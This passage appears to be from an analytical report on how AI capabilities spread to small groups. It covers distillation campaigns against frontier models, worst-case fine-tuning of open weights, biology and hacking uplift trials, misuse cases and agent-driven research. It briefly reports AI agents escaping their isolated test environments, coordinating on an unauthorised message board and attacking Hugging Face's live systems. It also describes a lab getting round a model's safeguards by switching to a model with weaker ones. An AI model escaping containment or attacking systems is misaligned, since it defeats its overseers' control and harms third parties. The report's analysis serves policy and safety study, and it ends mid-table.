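The gap in scores is a fairer test. *AI* (2026), a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, suggests that the largest developers' advantage may already have peaked. Epoch's index doesn't yet show a decline. The average gap was 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026, with wide error bars on both. On individual tests, the gap depends on whether there is a ceiling, as Fogelson and colleagues argued it should. In CAISI's three mathematics contests, GLM-5.2 came within about two points of the best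 model because all the models score close to 100%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

The evidence that the gap is closing is stronger for models that run on a single graphics card. Gundlach and colleagues also modelled a user with a fixed budget for running models. They found that the gap in running models closes much sooner than the gap in training them, because the size of model that a fixed budget can run grows about ninefold a year. In Epoch's data on users' votes, models that run on a gaming card gained 125 points a year while the best models gained 80. Rich companies such as Alibaba and OpenAI trained many of those small models, so the convergence is in what a person can run at home and is little evidence of what a person could build.

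### Companies that stop publishing

All of these lags depend on someone choosing to publish a model's weights, and very few companies that build near the frontier do so. Meta, whose Llama briefly closed the gap in 2024, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only as a hosted service. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index, compared with 158 for the best model of any kind and 152 for the best open-weight model that month, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Publishing Muse Spark's weights would have roughly halved the gap. Alibaba still publishes many models but has kept some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, on its own servers.

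Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests, during which only selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's tests, the model found known flaws more often than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, but came third behind them at exploiting flaws. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected with more post-training. The company must have expected some improvement, since Axios reports that it had let the model practise finding vulnerabilities.

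GLM-5.3's weights came out after the two weeks, under a licence that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary caution with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. The two weeks added little to the half-year lag. The delay also gave less protection than it seemed to, because GLM-5.3 shares a base model with GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Another company with enough skill and compute could have done similar post-training.

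The Chinese government may now have more influence on the lag than any one company. Cheung and Wang argue that it supports open weights to compensate for weakness, because publishing helps offset the shortage of compute and gives Chinese chipmakers popular models to design for. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included a ban on publishing them, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. Gradient Flow stressed in *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* that officials had decided nothing at that point. By August, Cheung and Wang saw a tiered system emerging, in which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

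Beijing then announced draft export controls. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described them as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and nobody replaced them, the lag would grow by about a month every month. Capabilities already in published weights, including the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, would stay available.

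## Experiments in copying and adapting a stronger model

Companies that publish their models' weights stay within months of the leaders partly because they can train on the output of the leaders' models. AI companies also routinely use this technique, called distillation, to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer of the student first collects questions and sends them to the teacher. Next it saves the answers, together with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if it can get it, and usually discards those that are wrong or badly written. It then fine-tunes the student on the rest. Given a question *x* and the teacher's answer, a string of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

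loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote next. The loss reaches zero only if the student would have written the same answer with complete certainty.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a developer that owns the teacher can train the student to match all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives "doctor" 70% and "nurse" 25%, the student learns from both numbers, so it learns more from each example than it would from the text alone.

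The company Hugging Face used this fuller method in 2019 on BERT, a Google model for analysing text. Its student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% may be too low, because the DistilBERT paper gives the same ratio when it compares DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours with the roughly 24,600 used to train RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor to BERT. The figure also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

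### Cheap copies since 2023

Researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca in March 2023 for less than $600 by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. They used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to expand 175 tasks written by people into 52,000 tasks with answers, which cost under $500 in fees. Fine-tuning on these took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost under $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

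Two months later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), from the University of California, Berkeley, gave good reasons to distrust that kind of comparison. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned its confident, well-organised style, and used it even when their facts were wrong. Starting from a larger base model improved performance, but adding more ChatGPT answers barely helped. Imitation worked well only on a narrow task for which the model had seen many examples.

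In January 2025, the s1 project, by researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere, used a stronger model's reasoning to train a weaker one. The researchers chose 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected written reasoning for them from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on this material took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about 7 chip-hours, which would cost $21 at the $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy paid. On AIME 2024, a contest for strong American school students, the model's score rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 17, compared with 18 for the Gemini model. Two of the additional correct answers came from a technique that extends the model's reasoning when it would otherwise end.

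In the same month, DeepSeek compared distillation with the main alternative, training by trial and error. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0% on AIME. Another, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, scored 72.6%, not far below R1's own 79.8%. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with about as many parameters as the full GPT-2, scored 28.9%, three times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

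These results answer part of the Berkeley critique, because mathematics problems have checkable answers and style alone can't raise a score. But they also fit the paper's other claim, that the base model sets the limit. Training on all 59,000 questions collected for s1, rather than a thousand, took 394 chip-hours instead of 7 and gave no real improvement. A thousand examples can't have taught Qwen much new mathematics. They probably trained it to use mathematics it had already learned, by working through problems at greater length. A student model without that background would likely gain less.

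### Improving an open model further

A group can also start from an open model and improve it by reinforcement learning, without copying anyone's answers. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this twice in 2026. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, raised Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code from 30.1% to 42.3% on FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition designed. The announcement names 17 people. In September the company repeated the exercise with Kimi K3, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports these scores:

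| Model | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, before Cognition's training | 44.2% | 21.5% |
| SWE-2, after it | 50.0% | 27.3% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 57.9% |

On Cognition's own benchmark, SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests command-line work, it scored less than half as high as Fable 5.1, although the training added about the same number of points on both benchmarks. A follower can match the leaders on the tasks it trains for and still be well behind on others, much as the Berkeley group found with imitation.

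Cognition is smaller than Moonshot, but it isn't a small group like the amateurs or crime syndicates that RAND describes. Reinforcement learning on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a great many chips.

### Distillation by rival companies

Most of the public evidence on large-scale distillation comes from Anthropic, which forbids it in its terms of service and doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign run by MiniMax, one of the three companies, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

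Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists seven companies and much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
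| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not stated | |
| SenseTime | None | Not stated | |

Distillation on this scale is expensive. Opus 4.7, one of the models Alibaba targeted, costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is here with 3x cheaper fast mode*. If the average exchange had 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $8.3 million at the listed price, and exchanges in which a model works as an agent are often much longer. A large company can easily afford that, but a crime syndicate in RAND's scheme has only $1 million for one operation.

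The counts measure how often the companies queried Claude and are weaker evidence of how much their models improved. Some of the exchanges had purposes other than imitation. Z.ai used most of the 3 million exchanges from one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected, and DeepSeek had Claude grade other models' answers. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it holds most of the account records behind the accusations.

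The September report describes Anthropic's own experiments, in which distilling a frontier model could give the student dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student, and if the finding is right, a teacher that refuses dangerous questions can still pass on dangerous skills.

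Refusals had some effect on Z.ai. Before it released GLM-5.3, the company tried to learn hacking skills from Fable. Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results, so Z.ai switched to another American company's best model, which Z.ai's staff thought had weaker safeguards. The protection therefore depended on the strong model with the weakest safeguards.

### How the accused responded

China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless in September 2026. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times). When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, the company did not answer a request for comment from Global Times (Chen and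 Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, telling reviewers for *Nature* that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web pages that may contain AI-written text.

The NSA, CISA and FBI dispute this. Their joint advisory (2026) asserts that DeepSeek distilled American models to train both V3 and R1. It also names five other companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. DeepSeek's published training costs already leave out the cost of its own experiments. If the agencies are right, they also leave out what the American models contributed.

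The evidence about Kimi K3 is thinner. In July the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A day later, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw no evidence for this and credited the model's technical innovations. In its September report, Anthropic said the campaigns it traced targeted its Opus models, but did not say how much K3 gained from them.

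### Defences and their price

The leading companies now mainly protect their models' reasoning, because it is better training material than finished answers. Claude, for example, returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic tested how well this works by training student models on the reasoning of Opus 4.8. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许's report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. VentureBeat gives Opus 4.8's score as 88.6%. Using summaries therefore roughly doubled the gap between the student and Opus 4.8, from 8.2 percentage points to 16.8, but the student could still program well.

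Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the amount of data distillers harvest has fallen by 90% to 99% with further restrictions, better detection and faster bans. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and now charges for requests that its filters block. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A company that does nothing to stop distillers therefore earns more in the short run, and distillers blocked elsewhere can move to it.

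OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a similar mix of model training, filters and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers need to read the reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Losing that warning is a real drawback for safety, which the companies have so far accepted.

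These defences work better against industrial campaigns than against small projects. A project on the scale of s1 needs only a thousand good examples, and Anthropic counted about 150,000 times as many exchanges from Alibaba.

The law has moved more slowly than the companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the US government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to named organisations. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass House bill 8283, which targets distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) then recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction. It also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

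### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A model's weights are more useful to a follower than its answers, and safeguards built into published weights can be removed cheaply. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the test.

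The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on competition-style security puzzles. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below "High" risk in both fields. It might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

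This is a better test than measuring the model as released, because attackers can modify it. OpenAI is also more skilled at such training than almost any group that might misuse the model. But the result dates from 2025, and later groups will have better methods and data to apply to the same weights. Comparing the model with other open models also means that the standard shifts as new ones are released. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one passes, but the danger can still increase greatly over many releases.

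### Why followers still need a leader

DeepSeek concluded from its own experiment that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing limits would still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. CNAS (2026) similarly describes distillation as a dependable way for Chinese developers to be faster followers. Distillation shortens what Pilz and colleagues call the critical period, which can't begin until someone has built the stronger model. Distillation can't end that period until others get the stronger model's answers.

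A developer can therefore delay followers by limiting who may use a model. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone who can run Kimi K3 can collect as many of its answers as their computing power allows, without Moonshot seeing the questions.

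## How few people are needed: trials, AI agents and reported misuse

A group that has rented, downloaded or copied a model still needs people who can use it. In RAND's scheme, a crime syndicate has ten people and a leading state-backed group has a hundred. If a model could do the work of some of these people, the minimum group would be smaller even if prices stayed the same. Researchers measure this effect as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources alone.

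### Novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But according to METR (2026), it was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site tested this that summer with 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

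*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

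Among the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55% of those without it. That difference just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

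The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, fairly describes the results as a positive trend without a significant advantage on the hardest measure.

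For head count, the control group is at least as interesting. Five beginners taught themselves the core tasks in eight weeks from search engines and videos. The smallest group for those tasks was already one person, provided that someone else supplied the laboratory. If ten such beginners worked separately, the chance that at least one would succeed is about even:

1 − (1 − 0.066)¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

A real project would be much harder than the trial, because Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to join them into one project. A trial on proxy tasks like these can fairly compare how two groups of people do on parts of the work, but it can't show whether either group could do all of it. Forecasters made a similar allowance when they considered what a repeat of the trial might find. They predicted that a fivefold uplift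 in the laboratory would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

### Wrong advice or missing skill

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) weakens some people's conclusion that the result proves laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, a lack of which also held back past weapons programmes. In the original count, 56 participants with AI had requested the right materials for one of the core tasks and only 12 of them completed it, which suggested that they lacked hands-on skill. But the laboratory notebooks show that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41% (12 out of 29), not 21% (12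 out of 56).

The models had often given wrong advice about choosing the materials and the method, which is work a computer can do. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. The researchers accept that the people with a wrong plan might have failed at the lab work anyway. Still, repeating the trial with current models would probably show more uplift.

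AI already gives novices a large uplift on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, some of which took many hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had no more than half an hour per question. The study assigned only some participants at random. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them.

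UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which non-experts wrote step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. With AI, their odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with AI, or 2.7 times as high. The article also quotes AISI's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an AI model. That is true, but some of Active Site's novices succeeded without one.

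*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether AI helps people plan a whole attack. The participants had a little scientific education, in most cases at least one university-level course but no degree in the subject. One group planned with a search engine, another with an unreleased AI model, and a third first without the model and then with it. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan graded its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The model's instructions were sometimes as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Amazon was testing its own model, and the participants only wrote plans.

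Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that someone with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and is more likely to notice a bad answer, and so may gain more. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use agents to test far more designs than before. The trials above also measured individuals, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that uplift to groups and institutions matters too. The smallest group able to build a biological capability might be one trained biologist with two helpers and a model, which a trial of lone beginners doesn't test.

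### Hacking trials and the agents that followed

RAND ran a comparable hacking trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It had 157 participants, some of them novices and some with technical training, and half were given AI tools. Everyone tried to carry out simulated attacks from start to finish. On the easiest attack, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI, and the differences between the groups with and without AI were generally not statistically significant. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request, which slowed them down.

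RAND published this on 28 May 2026, and four weeks later published a follow-up suggesting that the result was already out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models that anyone could use in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had been given eight hours. The person supervising the agent contributed no real knowledge of security and did little more than deal with stuck processes.

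The difference is that the trial had tested chatbots, which advise a person who then does the work, and the follow-up tested an agent that does the work itself. The agent was also more capable. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model can complete alone, with 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Over the eight months between the trial's models and the follow-up's, that comes to a little more than a threefold increase:

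2^(8 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 3.3

The challenges had no defenders, so they are weak evidence of how attacks would fare against a company that monitors its network. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that AI also helps defenders. But for attacks on neglected systems, it is no longer useful to ask how much a model helps a novice, because the novice hardly contributes.

A 72-hour hacking competition, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, had a similar result. About 73% of the teams with agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, and the advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams (Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*). The teams chose whether to use AI, so part of the difference may come from the teams themselves rather than the agents.

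| Study | Sample | Compared with | Result with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | 0.79 times the success rate on core laboratory tasks | 0.24–2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, all tasks pooled | The same 153 | Internet only | 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task | 0.74–2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | 4.16 times the accuracy on biology problems | 2.63–6.87 |
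| UK AISI | Non-experts | Internet only | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | 2.8–7.9 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | No AI | 18 points more completions for novices, 5 for technical users, on the easiest attack | Generally not significant |
| Help Net Security | 1,078 teams | Teams without AI | 73% solved a challenge, against 46% | Not randomised |

Laboratory trials can go out of date in the same way, though probably more slowly. A new model can do a novice's computer work as soon as it is released, but it can only give better advice on bench work unless the laboratory has robots.

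### Attacks attributed to one person

Unlike trials, reported cases of misuse involve real victims, but they have no control group, and investigators have to infer how many people took part.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and had threatened to publish the data. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. This is better evidence than most because the requests went through Anthropic's service, where the company could see them. Anthropic judged that such a campaign would once have taken a team. In RAND's scheme, an operation of that size would fit the ten-person crime syndicate better than the lone professional.

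In January 2026, the Israeli security company Check Point described VoidLink, a set of malicious programs for Linux servers so elaborate that it looked like the work of a well-funded team. Planning documents the developer had left exposed pointed to a single person working with an AI coding tool. The documents set out a schedule of about 30 weeks for three teams, but the code was working within about a week and soon grew to 88,000 lines. Check Point had found no infections when it first described the malware.

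The 30-week schedule is weak evidence of what the work would have taken without AI, because an AI model wrote much of the plan and the three teams existed only on paper. The size and quality of the code are better evidence, and they suggest that it would otherwise have taken several programmers months to write. The developer was evidently skilled, so AI replaced colleagues in this case rather than expertise.

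In February 2026, Amazon's security staff reported a case in which AI came closer to replacing expertise. An individual or small group with limited technical skill used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon thought an attack on this scale would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The attackers got in through weak passwords and exposed settings, and when they met a well-defended network they usually moved on to an easier one. This fits RAND's results, in which AI gave the most help to beginners on easy targets.

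In July 2026, AI agents carried out an attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents got onto the internet from their isolated environments and set up an unauthorised message board. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's live systems. No human attackers were involved, so in one sense the number of people required had fallen to zero. The incident is evidence that software can supply the labour for a large coordinated attack, but it is poor evidence that a small group could pay for one, because the agents ran inside one of the world's richest AI companies.

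The reported cases are probably not typical. Companies find attackers who use the companies' own services or leave their files exposed, so they may miss a careful attacker who uses a downloaded model. Companies that sell AI or security products also have reasons to publicise dramatic cases. Lone hackers did serious damage long before they had AI, so one person behind an attack doesn't by itself mean that the minimum group size has fallen. A stronger sign is that one person now attacks many organisations at once or writes in a week what looks like a team's output.

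### Agents as AI researchers

The capabilities discussed so far have been attacks. Building or improving a model requires people with rarer skills, but AI agents have begun to do some of that work too. In a small example from March 2026, an agent improved nanochat's training recipe.

Gusev and Bernal Neira, both at Purdue University, tested how much research AI agents can do in other fields. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, some papers and tools, and an instruction to make real progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The researchers estimate that reviewing it all would take them months, and they have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked.

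They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from producing results to checking them. In AI research, that bottleneck does little to stop small groups without experts, who would otherwise gain little from having more work they couldn't judge. Anyone can test whether a new training method works by running it and reading the score, as on the nanochat leaderboard, even without understanding the method.

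There is no such shortcut in biology, where each test takes days at the bench, so choosing the right one matters more. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for the decision the laboratory had made. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but seldom chose the right next one. One-sentence hints helped, so the agents apparently had the knowledge but did not apply it when it was needed. Better training may be enough to fix this, but for now a group without a biologist would have no one to make these decisions.

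### Whether agents replace experts or reward compute

If agents can do a researcher's work, a small group no longer has to recruit from the few people who know how to train large models. Gusev and Bernal Neira think that no single company or institution can control how fast this kind of research spreads, because anyone with access to current models can do it. But they also worry that whoever has the largest computing budget may become the best researcher.

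Two mathematical results they describe show how widely the bill can vary. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was then still open. The model proved an important partial result, after coordinating about sixty subagents and writing about 31 million tokens. The following month, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had produced, in 88 hours, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and formalising the proof and checking it by computer took another 17 hours. At the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Opus 4.7, used here only as an illustration, the output would cost

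31 million tokens × $25 per million = $775

130 billion tokens × $25 per million = $3.25 million

On RAND's scale, an amateur could afford the first. A state-backed group could afford the second, but a crime syndicate could not. Neither needed a large research staff to produce the initial proof, though people did a lot of checking afterwards, at least on the Riemann result. Once agents do the work, the size of a research team depends on how much compute someone can pay for.

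Research staff made up at most 49% of the cost of the four large models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so replacing every researcher with free AI agents would cut the total by less than half. Agents could therefore reduce the number of people needed for a large model from a few hundred to a few, but the project would still need most of its budget, mainly for chips, unless the agents also found ways to do more with each hour of chip time. The saving would be a much larger share of the total for a project the size of GPT-2, where salaries cost far more than computing.

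The leaders can use agents too, and they have more chips for the agents to experiment on. They can also use their best models before anyone outside has them. OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen faster since February 2026, which would fit with agents speeding up its research, but it also fits with gw's simpler explanation that the company had fixed an old problem.

These two views are compatible in the way that Pilz and colleagues' access and performance effects are. A group has to run new experiments to push past the best existing model, and compute will probably keep the leaders ahead in that work. A group using published methods to reach a level that others have already reached needs fewer experiments and more of the engineering that kept OPT's team restarting its machines for two months, much of which agents can plausibly do. Since a dangerous capability is usually a fixed level of performance,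 agents replacing experts seems likely to affect the minimum group more than the leaders' growing advantage does.

### Who the first attackers might be

An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that many predicted terrorist uses of AI remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable, and easy to get and adapt. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues take the threat more seriously. They examine how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

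An attacker who relies on other people's mistakes does not have to build anything, so a group far too small to train a model could carry out such an attack. The Combating Terrorism Center's test also helps predict which kind of attack such a group might choose. A hacking agent that costs less than $20 and needs no expertise passes the test, at least against poorly defended systems. Laboratory help fails it, because about 95% of novices who received that help had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks. On this evidence, the first serious AI-enabled attack by one or two unskilled people is more likely to be a cyberattack, while a biological attack would probably still need someone with laboratory training.

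## Comparison with biotechnology

In biology, the minimum group began to shrink decades before AI models could help with laboratory work. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people in the 1980s. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its nominally civilian arm, Biopreparat, put the total at about 60,000. In 2002, three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built a working poliovirus from DNA they bought.

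This comparison exaggerates how much the smallest group has shrunk, because the two groups had different capabilities. The Soviet programme developed, tested and produced weapons for use in a war, while the three scientists made a laboratory sample of one small virus. Building a virus from its genetic sequence is a narrower capability, and its record since 2002 is a fairer guide to how group size has changed.

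### Viruses built from their sequences

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, explain why the poliovirus result changed the policy debate even though it did not surprise virologists. Researchers had published the virus's sequence in 1981 and soon afterwards used a DNA copy of it to make cells produce the virus. They had started from the virus itself, whereas Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer needed only published data and commercial DNA. Their paper gives no cost, but press reports put it at $300,000 over three years, paid by the US Defense Department.

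In 2003 a team of four led by Hamilton Smith and Craig Venter assembled the genome of a harmless phage in two weeks. King and colleagues later used the same phage as the template for their AI-designed genomes.

The 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, took much longer to rebuild because nobody had its sequence. Jeffery Taubenberger's group spent about nine years recovering the sequence from preserved tissue. The 2005 paper on the rebuilt virus has 11 authors from several institutions, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) allowed only one of them, Terrence Tumpey, to handle the live virus.

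Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published their synthesis of the horsepox virus in 2018, as a step towards a vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but it is related to smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. The magazine *Science* reported in 2017 that the synthesis took about six months and cost about $100,000.

| Published | Virus | Authors | Time | Cost | Genome length (letters) |
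|---|---|---|---|---|---|
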